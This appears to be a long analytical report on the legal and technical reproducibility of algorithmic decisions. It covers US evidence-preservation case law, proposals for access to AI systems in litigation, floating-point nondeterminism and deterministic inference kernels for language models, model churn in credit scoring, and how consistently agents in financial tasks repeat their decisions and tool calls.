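American criminal law has a separate rule for evidence that the police have lost or destroyed. In *California v. Trombetta* (1984), officers had tested drivers' breath with a machine called the Intoxilyzer without keeping samples. The drivers argued that they could not challenge the results without them. The Supreme Court ruled against the drivers, holding that the Constitution requires the state to preserve evidence only if its value to the defence was apparent before it was lost and the defendant cannot obtain comparable evidence by other reasonably available means. The Court reasoned that a stored sample would almost always have confirmed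 the reading, and that the drivers could also inspect the machine, see its calibration results and question the officer who had operated it.

In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), police investigating a sexual assault had failed to refrigerate the victim's clothing, so experts could no longer get useful results from it. The Supreme Court held that when police lose evidence that might have helped the defendant if tested, they violate the Constitution only if they acted in bad faith. Justice Blackmun dissented, arguing that a trial can be unfair whatever the motives of the police. In 2000, a newer DNA test on the remaining material cleared Larry Youngblood, who had been convicted of the crime.

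Suppose a benefits agency's model flags a claim as fraudulent, the agency replaces the model in a routine update and deletes the old version, and prosecutors later charge the claimant. The claimant can argue that tests on the old version might have revealed a mistake, which makes it potentially useful evidence under *Youngblood*, but the argument would probably fail without proof of bad faith. It may fail even if a request for the old version was pending when the agency deleted it. In *Illinois v. Fisher* (2004), the Supreme Court found no violation where police had followed their normal procedures in destroying suspected cocaine while the defendant's request for it was still open.

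The claimant would have a better case if the agency's engineers had already found a fault in the old version that affected similar claims. That version's value to the claimant would then have been apparent, and the dispute would turn to whether the claimant could get comparable evidence elsewhere. The analogy with the breath test is imperfect here because in *Trombetta* the sample was gone but the machine could still be inspected, as with the German cameras. An agency that deletes a model removes the machine itself, though the claimant's data may survive.

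The current model is a poor replacement, at least for borderline cases like Han's case 2270. A backup from the supplier would be much better. Records of other claims that the old version handled could also help, depending on the question. Cen and colleagues describe MiDAS, a program that Michigan used from 2013 to 2015 to decide unemployment fraud cases with no human involvement. The state's auditor later reviewed more than 22,000 of its fraud findings and concluded that 93 percent involved no fraud. The auditor could establish this from the case files, without rerunning MiDAS. But a high error rate doesn't show how the program reached its finding about a particular person.

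These constitutional rules bind the state in criminal cases. In federal civil cases, a party may have to remedy the harm to its opponent if it should have kept electronic information for a lawsuit, did not take reasonable steps to keep it, and the information cannot be replaced. The heaviest penalties, such as telling the jury to presume that the information was unfavourable, require proof that the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. McMahon refused to penalise the government over the Signal messages because that proof was missing. A bank that deletes a model on schedule is therefore much safer than one that deletes it after a rejected applicant has threatened to sue.

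A court may also allow routine deletion when it thinks the material is unimportant. Canadian immigration officers used a tool called Chinook to view visa applications in a spreadsheet, and the department deleted the spreadsheets every day. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), the Federal Court remarked that this might not be best practice, but it ordered no change because it accepted that the spreadsheets only rearranged information stored elsewhere. Without the spreadsheets, nobody can show whether the arrangement influenced the officers.

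### Whether one kind of access can replace another

Cen and colleagues argue that access should be considered as a whole, whereas many of these disputes were about one item, such as the raw data or the source code. They list seven things that a system's owner usually has and a challenger lacks: the model, the data, the documentation, the system's usage logs, expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure. A challenger who can't get one of these may be able to prove the same point with a combination of others. For example, a challenger who can't see inside the model could use good documentation and enough computing power to test it systematically from the outside.

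They turn this into a three-part test for judges. The judge begins by comparing what each side has. The request fails if the challenger can already prove the claim, or could not prove it even with everything the owner has. The judge then weighs the benefit of the requested access against the risk to the owner, and compares the result with a baseline, which is the least access that would let the challenger reproduce the elements of the claim. The request passes if

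benefit of requested access / risk of requested access ≥ benefit of baseline access / risk of baseline access

Finally, the owner may propose an alternative, such as a secure test environment or a neutral expert. It must serve the challenger's purpose equally well without lowering the ratio of benefit to risk. An owner who prefers to disclose nothing may instead let the court draw an unfavourable conclusion.

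Suppose a rejected job applicant claims that a screening program discriminates by age. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the baseline is permission to submit test applications, with a benefit of 60 and a risk of 20, for a ratio of 3. A request for the source code, with a benefit of 90 and a risk of 60, has a ratio of 1.5 and fails because it is below the baseline. A request for anonymised records of past applicants, with a benefit of 40 and a risk of 10, has a ratio of 4 and passes.

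The baseline is the most useful part of the proposal. It ties access to the claim, so the owner cannot defeat every request by citing trade secrets, and the challenger cannot demand everything. The measure of benefit is harder to defend. Cen and colleagues define it as what the challenger would have to spend to get equivalent access elsewhere, and they deliberately leave out how likely the access is to prove the claim. Access to a model that is very expensive to copy would therefore score high even if a cheap set of logs would be far better evidence. The test also starts from a claimant's cause of action. The defendants in the TrueAllele cases had none, so a judge would have to use a different baseline for them, perhaps the least access needed to challenge the program's reliability.

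Whether one kind of access can replace another depends on what the challenger wants to find out. Suppose the job applicant is allowed to send the program pairs of applications that are identical except for age. If the older candidate keeps getting the lower score, age matters to the result. The source code might not show this, because it doesn't include the trained weights. Even with the weights, a reader could rarely interpret them. But the tests have to run on the version that rejected the applicant, and the employer may say that version has been replaced.

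Source code is better for finding rare faults. If a program has 20 yes-or-no inputs and a faulty rule that applies to exactly one combination of them, someone who tries 1,000 of the 1,048,576 possible combinations at random has about a 0.1 percent chance of hitting the fault. Someone reading the code might see the rule straight away. Testing from the outside had failed to catch FST's missing genetic locations, for example. A tester could in principle have found the omission by working out some results by hand and comparing them with the program's, but would probably have tried this only if they already suspected something of the kind.

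Neither kind of access would have solved the Houston problem, which was a lack of other people's data. Sometimes records of past results alone are enough. Stewart cites a 2023 settlement of $365,000 with the tutoring company iTutorGroup, after a US government agency used outcomes across applicants to show that the hiring software screened out older people.

Owners can also offer data that don't answer the question. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over software that screens job applicants, the plaintiffs want to know who applied, what scores they received and who advanced. Workday has agreed to hand over data used to train one part of its software to recognise skills, and has suggested the plaintiffs could use them for their own analysis. According to Cen and colleagues, such data may show what the software learned from, but not whether it rejected one group more often than another.

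They see a similar risk with retired models. In their example, a publisher accuses a developer of training a language model on its articles. The publisher wants to compare models released before an article appeared with similar models released afterwards. If only the later models can reproduce the text, it is unlikely that they just predicted it. The developer says the old models are no longer running and offers to search the training data instead. For this claim, the search could be as good or better, since it looks for the article directly. But a search of the training data wouldn't help someone find out how a deleted credit model had treated their application.

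A judge cannot always settle equivalence in advance, because a challenger has to say what they want to prove before seeing the system. *Pickett* shows how much can depend on a fault that no outsider knew to look for.

### Outcomes in 168 cases

Stewart collected 168 legal disputes about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025 and compared their outcomes with the challengers' access to evidence. Among the 120 disputes that had ended, challengers with at least some access succeeded in 101 of 109 (93 percent), while those with no access succeeded in 1 of 11. Success meant a favourable judgment, a court order, an official finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

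Challengers with full access succeeded in 45 of 51 cases, slightly less often than those with partial access, who succeeded in 56 of 58. All six failures with full access were in cases against online platforms. A US statute known as Section 230 shields platforms from much liability for what their users post, and evidence cannot help a challenger whose claim the law does not recognise.

Stewart warns that the figures do not show that access causes success. People with strong cases are more likely to sue and to obtain evidence, and a single researcher classified all the cases. The group without access had only 11 finished cases, and another 17 were still running. Depending on how those 17 end, its success rate could be anywhere from 4 to 64 percent.

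Another problem is that, in borderline cases, Stewart counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and as having none if their claims remained general. Specific claims are also a sign of a strong case, so this definition may account for some of the link between access and success. The study is better evidence that people rarely win while a system stays closed than of how many would win if it were opened.

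Stewart proposes a right to query the system with changed inputs before any lawsuit begins, without seeing inside it. This resembles Han's three tests on case 2270, except that the applicant would choose the changes. Querying would be cheaper than a lawsuit and would protect trade secrets fairly well. It would also have the usual limits of query access, including the need to test the version that made the decision.

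### Proposed Rule 707

The disputes so far have mostly been about what a challenger may see. A court can also refuse to admit a machine's result unless the party relying on it shows that it is reliable. Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence already requires this of expert witnesses, including those who use AI, but it does not clearly apply when someone without expertise presents the result. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator.

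A proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying Rule 702's reliability requirements to machine results offered without an expert. The evidence rules committee published a draft in August 2025 and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026)). Some critics thought the draft's term "machine-generated" was far too broad. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* recounts that the American Association for Justice feared it would cover routine evidence such as location data. The Department of Justice thought Rule 702 was already sufficient. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said the problem was already arising in criminal cases.

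In May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend Rule 707 for the time being, so it remains a draft with no force in court. Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) sets out a revised version that covers only artificial intelligence. The party offering the result would have to give notice and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system had reliably produced it, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The committee above it also took no action in June, and a symposium on whether the rule is needed was due in October (LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*).

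Even if adopted, the rule would not require anyone to keep an old model or let an opponent test it. But the party offering a result would have to show that the system had applied reliable methods properly to the facts of the case. That could be hard for a version that no longer exists, and the party that had deleted it would bear the consequences. If judges accepted the developer's own validation studies as proof instead, an opponent could end up in the same position as the defendant in *Chubbs*.

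## Why an identical re-run is often impossible, and when it is not

Keeping the old version of a system does not guarantee that it will return the old output. A short formula like Han's credit model usually will, because the program performs the same few steps each time. But the same language model can return different text for the same request, even with all random choice switched off, mainly because of the way computers add numbers.

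### Adding the same numbers in a different order

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that places the point. Language models commonly use a compact format called BF16, which keeps eight significant binary digits, equivalent to between two and three decimal digits. The next number after 1 that BF16 can represent is 1.0078125, so anything in between has to round to one of the two.

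Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, use the numbers a = 0.0016, b = 0.0027 and c = 1. If the computer adds a and b first, it gets about 0.0043. Adding c gives 1.0043, which is slightly closer to 1.0078125 than to 1, so it rounds up. If the computer adds b and c first, it gets 1.0027, which rounds to 1. Adding a gives 1.0016, which also rounds to 1. So

(a + b) + c = 1.0078125, but a + (b + c) = 1

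In the second order, each small number is lost because, on its own, it is too small to change the rounded total. FP32, a format with 24 binary digits, gives the same answer in both orders here, but Yuan and colleagues give another example where the last digits differ even in FP32.

A language model writes text in pieces called tokens, often whole words. To choose each token, it computes many long sums on a graphics processor (GPU), using small programs called kernels. A server handles requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change how a kernel divides up a sum. When there are few requests, the kernel may split each sum into parts to keep the whole processor busy, but when there are many, it may compute each sum without splitting it. This changes where the rounding happens, as in the example with three numbers.

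According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the kernels a language model uses are deterministic, but results vary for users because they do not control who else is using the server. An older explanation is that the GPU's parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order. Willison (2025) quotes the lab's reply that a typical model calculation usually contains no operation that this order would affect, and that the main cause is changing load. Yuan and colleagues still say that the order of addition depends on thread scheduling, the order in which the GPU runs its parallel tasks.

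The disagreement affects whether a decision can be reproduced exactly. If chance timing inside the chip were the cause, nobody could record enough to repeat the calculation. But if the cause is the batch, someone can repeat the result by controlling the batch or making the kernels insensitive to it.

The order of addition also changes with the GPU model, the software version and the choice of kernel, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025). The paper adds another cause of variation for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of their many sub-networks. These sub-networks can have limited capacity, so other people's requests may affect which of them process a given token.

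### How one word changes the rest

Most rounding differences have no visible effect. At temperature zero, the setting that switches off random choice, the model always takes the most probable token. A small shift in the probabilities changes that choice only if two tokens are nearly tied for most probable.

Yuan and colleagues show such a tie in two runs on the same question. In the first, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent, so it wrote "know". In the second, "have" reached 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent, so it wrote "have". From that word on, the runs continued different texts, so the differences between them could become large.

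Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the probabilities directly for four models. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 varied much less. A one-word verdict that the model is nearly certain of should therefore be fairly stable. A long chain of reasoning gives the model many more chances to reach a near-tie, and a verdict at the end depends on how each near-tie was resolved.

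According to Karvonen and colleagues, Thinking Machines Lab ran the same input through the model Qwen3-235B at temperature zero 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs.

Yuan and colleagues tested how much such differences affect scores. They ran four models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. The most variable was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that reasons at length before answering. In BF16, its scores on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups, which is less than three problems because the contest has only 30. The length of its answers to the same question also varied, with an average standard deviation of about 9,190 tokens. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation of its scores was only 1.04 points. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct,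 which does not reason at length, had a standard deviation of 1.71 points on AIME.

In FP32 the variation on AIME vanished for all four models, but small differences remained on other tests. FP32 also needs twice the memory of BF16, so Yuan and colleagues suggest storing the model in BF16 and calculating in FP32. With more digits, rounding changes the outcome of a near-tie less often, but the order of addition can still affect the result.

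Software settings can change the text a model generates even when the model and the GPU stay the same. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, switched between two sets of kernels for attention, one part of the model's calculation. The text changed on 39 to 55 percent of prompts, depending on the model. In a control test on one of the models, repeated runs with the same kernels differed on less than 1 percent of prompts.

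Verma also tested prefix caching, which saves the server from recalculating an opening passage that several prompts share. Switching it on changed the model's output on 34 to 47 percent of mathematics questions. Average accuracy barely changed, but between 1.1 and 2.0 percent of answers went from correct to wrong, and a similar share went from wrong to correct. A firm that checked only its overall error rate would miss these changes.

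### Kernels that add in a fixed order

Engineers have made much progress on the batch problem. A batch-invariant kernel adds up the numbers for each request in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab's kernels made 1,000 repeated runs identical to the last bit, but reduced the amount of text the server could produce by about 61.5 percent. The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, later cut the loss to about 34 percent.

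Other measurements show how much the slowdown depends on the set-up. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server on which a single request that needed determinism forced the whole batch through slower kernels and cut output by 56 percent. *CoRun* (2026) reports a loss of up to 74 percent. It instead keeps ordinary kernels and pads batches to a common shape, because most of these kernels give a token the same result wherever it sits in a batch of a given shape. *BlockLock* (2026) also keeps ordinary kernels and fixes the size and layout of the batch.

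Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) report the smallest slowdown for deterministic output, in *Detent*. They noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that output can vary because the server uses the batch to choose between them. By fixing the few values that this choice depends on, they kept the time per token to between 1.04 and 1.17 times that of the standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes. Slower generation is therefore a weaker excuse for not offering deterministic output than it was in 2025.

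Batch size is only one of the things that can vary. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines a deterministic system more broadly. Any two runs with the same model, configuration, prompt and initial state of the random-choice mechanism must produce the same token and bit-for-bit identical scores for all candidate tokens at every position both runs reach. This must hold however the server groups requests, divides up a long prompt or reuses earlier work.

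Existing deterministic modes did not always meet this definition. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) had announced that SGLang's mode was fully deterministic. Qin and colleagues tested that mode and a similar one in vLLM, another program, using two sets of attention kernels for each. With the model Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four combinations matched in every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, all four had mismatches in every type of test.

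The fourth combination failed one of its tests on Llama. All 296 comparisons across different batches matched, but Qin and colleagues also compared the scores computed while the model was writing an answer with those computed when they fed the finished answer back in, and only 3 of 384 matched. An auditor might well check a stored answer by feeding it back in, because that is much faster than generating it again. If the auditor did this with SGLang and compared the scores bit for bit, they could find mismatches almost everywhere, even though both the bank and the auditor had switched on the deterministic mode.

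Qin and colleagues built a program, Vosti, and used proof-checking software to verify that its output does not depend on such variations. It passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, though it runs more slowly than the standard modes. The guarantee assumes a fixed configuration, including the hardware. Karvonen and colleagues likewise expect an exact comparison to work only if the model, software and type of device all stay the same. A deterministic system can still repeat the same mistake every time.

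### Scales that cause no rounding

Another remedy lets two different kernels produce the same result. To save memory, operators often quantise a model, storing its weights as small whole numbers. Each group of weights has a scale, a factor that converts the whole numbers back to their proper size. Adding whole numbers involves no rounding, so the order does not affect the total, provided the total fits in the available space. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, therefore looks for the difference in the last step, where the kernel multiplies the total by two scales and rounds the result.

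The problem also occurs in decimal arithmetic. Suppose a calculator keeps three significant digits and multiplies 123 by two scales, 0.0345 and 0.567. Multiplying 123 by the first scale gives 4.24, and multiplying that by the second gives 2.40. Multiplying the two scales together first gives 0.0196, and multiplying 123 by that gives 2.41. If the scales were 0.1 and 0.01, the calculator would only move the decimal point, and both orders would give 0.123. Scales that are powers of two have the same effect in binary.

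Chen prepared the Qwen3 model with power-of-two scales at three sizes (1.7, 8 and 14 billion weights) and ran each with two kernels that vLLM treats as interchangeable. At every size, the two kernels produced different text for all eight prompts with the original scales, but byte-identical text for all eight with the new scales. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, changed by +0.32, −0.28 and +0.48 percent, so the models lost very little quality.

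The method requires the operator to quantise the model again from its original weights. Chen earlier overwrote only the scales, and perplexity rose by 157 percent. The totals also must not overflow, and the scaled values must not become so small that the format drops digits. Chen tested only one model family, one pair of kernels and one graphics card, with prompts that each produced 64 tokens. Larger models usually run on several GPUs and have to add results across them, which Chen did not test. The experiment also changed only the kernels for one type of calculation, so differences due to attention kernels or the batch could remain.

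To make a decision exactly repeatable, an organisation has to adopt one of these remedies before it makes the decision. A bank that made a decision with ordinary kernels can rerun it with deterministic ones and get the same answer every time, but that answer may not match the original. Requantising the model after the decision would be worse, because it changes the model itself.

### When the provider changes the model

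A bank that rents a model from a provider can lose the ability to repeat a decision even if the bank changes nothing. Han tested this with Claude Opus, which Anthropic runs for its customers, by giving the same instructions and 32 finance cases to four dated releases spanning 185 days. Han ran each case three times on each release and treated the first release's most common verdict on each case as the original decision. The second release matched the original decision in all 32 cases, but agreement then fell to 29 of 32 (0.906).

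Every changed verdict became more cautious, for example from buying a share to holding it. The third and fourth releases did not change the same cases, so an auditor could not tell from the overall rate which decisions to examine. Han compared only the verdicts, so the reasons may have changed more often. Han doesn't claim that the new verdicts were worse or attribute them to any particular change inside the model.

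Han describes the loss as a sum over the changes *j* that have happened since decision *d*:

M(d) = Σ μ(d, j) × (1 − π(d, j))

Here μ is how much a change matters to the decision, and π is 1 if the organisation can still restore the old state and 0 if it can't. The larger M is, the lower the historical reproducibility can be. Suppose a bank kept the old version after an update with a μ of 0.5, but kept nothing after another with a μ of 0.2. M is then 0.2. On this account, a decision may stay reproducible for years and then suddenly stop being reproducible. The results for Claude Opus fit this, since agreement held for one update and then fell. But four releases are too few to distinguish sudden drops from a gradual decline.

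Providers can also withdraw the controls that a replay needs, or never offer them. Claude Opus 5 rejects any request that sets the temperature to zero, with an error message that the setting is deprecated. Anthropic has never let customers set the random seed, the starting number from which a program generates its random choices.

Han tested how much such controls can matter by loosening them on Llama 3.2 3B, the small, locally run model whose verdicts had not varied at temperature zero. When Han left the temperature unset and varied the seed, an average of 91.2 percent of runs with one agent gave the most common verdict for their case, compared with 79.4 percent of runs with ten agents. When Han set neither the temperature nor the seed, the averages were 83.1 and 74.4 percent. These results do not predict how much a larger model would vary.

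The hosted models varied little. Claude Haiku 4.5, fixed to a dated release and set to temperature zero, departed from its usual verdict in 1 of 320 runs. Claude Opus 5, with the provider's default settings, did so in 1 of 960. In that run, the model referred a credit application that was a clear approval, and gave a defensible reason, a single delinquency on the applicant's record. The local model, at temperature zero, did not deviate in 320 runs.

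Han calls the two deviations "counterexamples rather than estimates". A single event cannot establish a rate, and the tests differed in their settings and number of runs, so the results are not evidence that Claude Opus 5 is three times as stable as Claude Haiku 4.5. The deviations do show that fixing every setting a provider offers does not guarantee the same verdict. They also make it harder to dismiss a mismatch as noise, because the new verdict may look just as reasonable as the old one.

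### DNA programs that sample at random

Random variation is older than language models, and forensic laboratories have long had to deal with it. TrueAllele, the program in the source-code disputes, estimates hundreds of unknown quantities, too many to try every combination, so it uses a method called Markov chain Monte Carlo. The method explores possible explanations of a DNA sample at random, spending more time on the more probable ones. Two runs therefore explore different explanations and return slightly different likelihood ratios.

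*TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence* compares two runs on each of 101 matches. The typical variation was 0.305 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 2. A ratio of 1 million might come out as 500,000 or 2 million on the next run.

*Development and validation of open-source software for DNA mixture interpretation* found similar differences between two runs of another program. For 72 mixtures that contained the person's DNA, the larger ratio was at most 3.4 times the smaller (3.33 billion versus 983 million), and in 94.4 percent of mixtures it was no more than twice as large. For people whose DNA was not in the mixture, the ratios differed by a factor of up to 10.7, but both ratios in that case were far below one in a trillion, so they still supported the same conclusion.

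Laboratories treat this variation as measurement error and try to estimate its size. In *Internal Validation of MaSTR™ Probabilistic Genotyping Software*, the analysts ran the program five times on the same data, calculated the mean and standard deviation, and checked whether longer runs gave more consistent results. For DNA mixtures from two or three people, preliminary tests showed that very long runs took more time without improving the results. *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* notes that validation studies of STRmix, another DNA program, have also examined the effect of run length.

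A laboratory could make its runs identical by fixing the random seed, if the software allows it. That would help someone check whether the laboratory had reported its calculation honestly. But five identical results from the same seed would not show how precise the method is, and a jury might take them as a sign of great certainty.

The *Frye* test, which the courts in *Chubbs* and *Pickett* applied to TrueAllele, does not require two runs to return the same number, since scientists can accept a method with a known margin of error. Variation between runs could still matter near a cut-off. If a laboratory reported only ratios above 1,000, and one run returned 800 and the next 1,600, the choice of run would decide whether the jury heard the evidence.

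### The case for demanding identity

Despite these difficulties, there are good reasons to ask for an identical re-run. A computer can compare the original output with the re-run's output by their hashes, short fingerprints that in practice differ if even one bit of the files is different. The person checking needs no knowledge of credit or DNA, and the parties can't reasonably dispute whether the outputs match.

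Requiring identical results also takes discretion away from the party under review. If small differences are acceptable, someone has to decide how small, and the audited organisation usually knows the most about the system and has the most to gain. In case 2270, for example, the bank could propose a tolerance just wide enough to declare the replay successful. A strict comparison can also reveal small faults. Chen found that a tolerance test missed most of the rounding faults deliberately introduced into a kernel.

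Verma considers identical tokens the right standard for forensic audits and for tracking down software faults, while production systems may only need stable task results. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (Radanliev, Maple and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of comparison. "Exact parity" means that the hashes match, and "semantic parity" means that the results agree within a tolerance chosen in advance, such as one millionth for machine-learning calculations. The paper treats a result that passes only the second test as benign drift, unless it breaks a policy rule. Setting the tolerance in advance prevents the bank's manoeuvre in case 2270, though someone still has to choose the number.

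An exact replay is most reasonable to expect when an organisation runs its own model on its own hardware and had a tested deterministic mode switched on when it made the decision. A mismatch then means that something has changed or that the record is wrong. If the model runs on a shared server without such a mode, a mismatch is much weaker evidence of either. For example, if a bank's stored answer is one of 80 that the model gives equally often, a correctly performed re-run would fail to match it 79 times out of 80.

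The bright-line rule also becomes less clear if the bank can try more than once. With 80 equally likely answers, the bank would have about a 92 percent chance of matching the stored one at least once in 200 attempts. A match would show that the model can produce the answer, not that it did so on the day. The reviewer would have to decide how many attempts to allow, which brings back some of the discretion the rule was meant to remove.

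A regulator could avoid this by requiring deterministic systems for certain decisions. The requirement would be clear, and firms would know about it before they chose a model. But it would exclude hosted models whose providers do not offer deterministic output, even if those models made better decisions.

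## Why a matching result can hide a different decision process

A deterministic system gives the same answer every time, but that answer may differ from the one the organisation originally gave. Even when the two answers match, the system may have reached them from different evidence. Both problems have appeared in experiments with credit models and language-model agents. Some systems in those experiments matched perfectly because they gave everyone the same answer.

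### Equally accurate models, different decisions

Han's credit experiment used neither a language model nor random choice. The training data for the refreshed scoring model included all the data the old one was trained on. Han compared the two versions' accuracy using AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen bad risk a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. The old version's AUC was 0.7901 and the refreshed version's was 0.7899.

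A bank that checked only the AUC would have had no reason to expect changed decisions, yet 23 of the 1,937 test applicants got a different decision. AUC depends only on how a model ranks applicants, not on the bank's thresholds.

Case 2270 shows what happened to the 23. The old score of 0.5580 was 0.0080 above the denial threshold, and the refresh moved it down by 0.0092, just far enough to turn the denial into a referral. If the score had fallen by only 0.0070, the applicant would still have been over the line. Han's rule is that a decision changes only if

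|new score − old score| > |old score − nearest threshold|

The score also has to move in the right direction to change the decision. If the score in case 2270 had risen by 0.0092, the model would still have denied the application.

The refresh changed these 23 applicants' decisions because their old scores were all within 0.0161 of a threshold. Their scores moved no further than a typical applicant's. Different thresholds would have affected different people. Han tried 39 pairs of thresholds, and each pair produced at least 14 changed decisions, with a median of 21.

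The rule can help a reviewer when the old model is gone. Suppose a bank knows that the refresh moved no score by more than 0.02. If an applicant's new score is 0.70, the old model must have denied the application too. If the new score is 0.5488, as in case 2270, the old decision could have been a referral or a denial, and only a record can show which. But the bank can know the 0.02 limit only if it compared the two versions before deleting the old one.

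Other models can change far more of their answers. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained small neural networks to classify molecules, for example by whether they are likely to be toxic. For each of nine data sets, they trained ten networks on random resamples of the same training data. Depending on the data set, two networks differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average but disagreed on 8.0 to 21.8 percent of the test molecules.

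Accuracy can stay almost the same because the changes cancel out. If 80 predictions in 1,000 go from right to wrong and another 80 go from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same, but 160 predictions have changed. The chemistry figures can't be used to estimate the rate in lending, because the training sets were small, with at most 4,658 molecules, and two resamples shared only about 40 percent of their data, whereas Han's refresh kept all of the old model's training data.

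Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, connect such changes with the more general fact that many different models can be almost equally good at the same task. An update replaces one of these models with another. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built 78 almost equally good models to predict which people leaving Catalan prisons would return to prison. All 78 made the same prediction for nearly 70 percent of the people released in 2019. The models disagreed mostly about people close to the cutoff, which fits Han's rule.

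The models agreed this often even though they weighted the facts about each person quite differently. Two of them could therefore class the same prisoner as likely to reoffend for different reasons. A prisoner who wanted to know what counted against them would need an explanation of the model the prison had used, even if another model made the same prediction.

### The same decision by different steps

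Agents can reach the same answer in more ways because they choose which tools to call and what to ask. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) used identical output as the main test of whether a financial system was fit for audit. *Replayable Financial Agents*, a later work from the same project, also compares the steps that led to the output.

The study covers 2,957 recorded runs of agents on two sets of invented cases. In the compliance task, the agent looks into a transaction alert and chooses whether to dismiss, investigate or escalate it. In the data task, the agent handles a faulty entry in financial data and chooses whether to fix it automatically, escalate it to a person or quarantine it. Hosted models ran three times on each case and local models eight times. The scores are the percentage of cases on which all runs matched.

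Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three runs on 84 percent of the data cases (42 of 50), but called the same tools in the same order on only 26 percent (13 of 50). So in at least 29 cases, the runs reached the same decision through different sequences of tool calls. In 22 cases, the runs used different sets of tools.

On the compliance cases, the same model used the same set of tools every time, so its call sequences differed only in the order of the calls or in how often it repeated them. Its decisions matched on 41 of 50 cases and its sequences on 22. Many of the differences in sequence may be harmless, like the reordered lookups that Pang and colleagues count as benign.

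A model can also use the same sequence of tools and reach a different decision. GPT-OSS 20B did this in three of the 50 compliance cases, repeating its sequence in 46 cases but its decision in only 43. A reviewer therefore can't infer from matching tool calls that the decisions match. Another model, Granite 3.3, made no tool calls in the compliance task, so it got a perfect score for repeating them.

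Case DQ-001, from the data task, involved a trade with a negative price. Claude Sonnet 4 chose quarantine in all three runs:

| Run | Tools called, in order | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Error details, earlier fixes, earlier fixes, reference data, escalation to a person | Quarantine |
| 2 | Error details, reference data, earlier fixes, earlier fixes, earlier fixes | Quarantine |
| 3 | Error details, reference data, earlier fixes, earlier fixes, earlier fixes | Quarantine |

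Suppose run 1 had been the original decision and the other two were replays. Both replays would have returned the right label, but neither would have reproduced the call for a human. That omission would matter a great deal to a reviewer checking whether the agent had sought human help, and perhaps not at all to one who only wanted to know what had happened to the faulty entry.

The logs behind these figures reliably preserve the names of the tools, but not what the agent sent them or what they returned, so nobody can tell whether the escalation in run 1 went through. When decisions changed between runs, the software rewrote the logs and left the tool results empty. The logs for the Claude models also record a temperature of zero, although the requests never set a temperature.

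The default labels for answers without a permitted decision are a bigger problem for the decision scores, because the default in the data task was "quarantine". Some of the matching decisions, including those in DQ-001, could therefore be failures to answer. This possibility is more worrying because *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) reports that quarantine was Claude Sonnet 4's most common decision on 49 of the 50 data cases. The 84 percent for decisions is less trustworthy than the 26 percent for tool names, because the defaults affected only the decisions.

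### Better logs, and still different evidence

In July 2026 Khatchadourian gave the same two tasks to newer models, with logs that kept the tools' inputs and results and with no default labels. Each model ran three times on each of 100 cases. This time the score for a case was the share of its runs that gave the most common result, which is a more generous measure. On that measure, the older 84 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 becomes 94.7 percent. The new runs gave these averages, in percent:

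| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 95.1 | 94.2 |
| Tool names, in order | 69.4 | 66.9 |
| Tool names, inputs and results, in order | 51.5 | 45.0 |

Khatchadourian had to exclude ten of the 200 combinations of model and case because each included a run without a valid record. These exclusions put one part of the experiment just below its planned minimum, but they are too few to explain the difference between the first row and the last.

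In case DQ-003, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and escalated the case each time. A log with only tool names would show three identical runs. But in the first run, the agent searched the earlier fixes and found nothing. In the other two, it used a slightly different search term and found a precedent for its decision, an entry describing 50 earlier cases that had ended in escalation.

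The agent also worded its reason for escalating differently each time, and the strictest comparison counts this as a difference. The figures in the last row therefore probably understate how often the runs agreed in substance.

DQ-011, one of the older cases, shows why even a single missing call can matter. In all eight runs, Qwen 2.5 7B decided to fix the faulty entry automatically. In seven of them, it then called the tool that applies the fix. In the other run, according to the log, it stopped after checking the proposed fix. That run has the same label as the rest, but there is no sign that the agent corrected the data.

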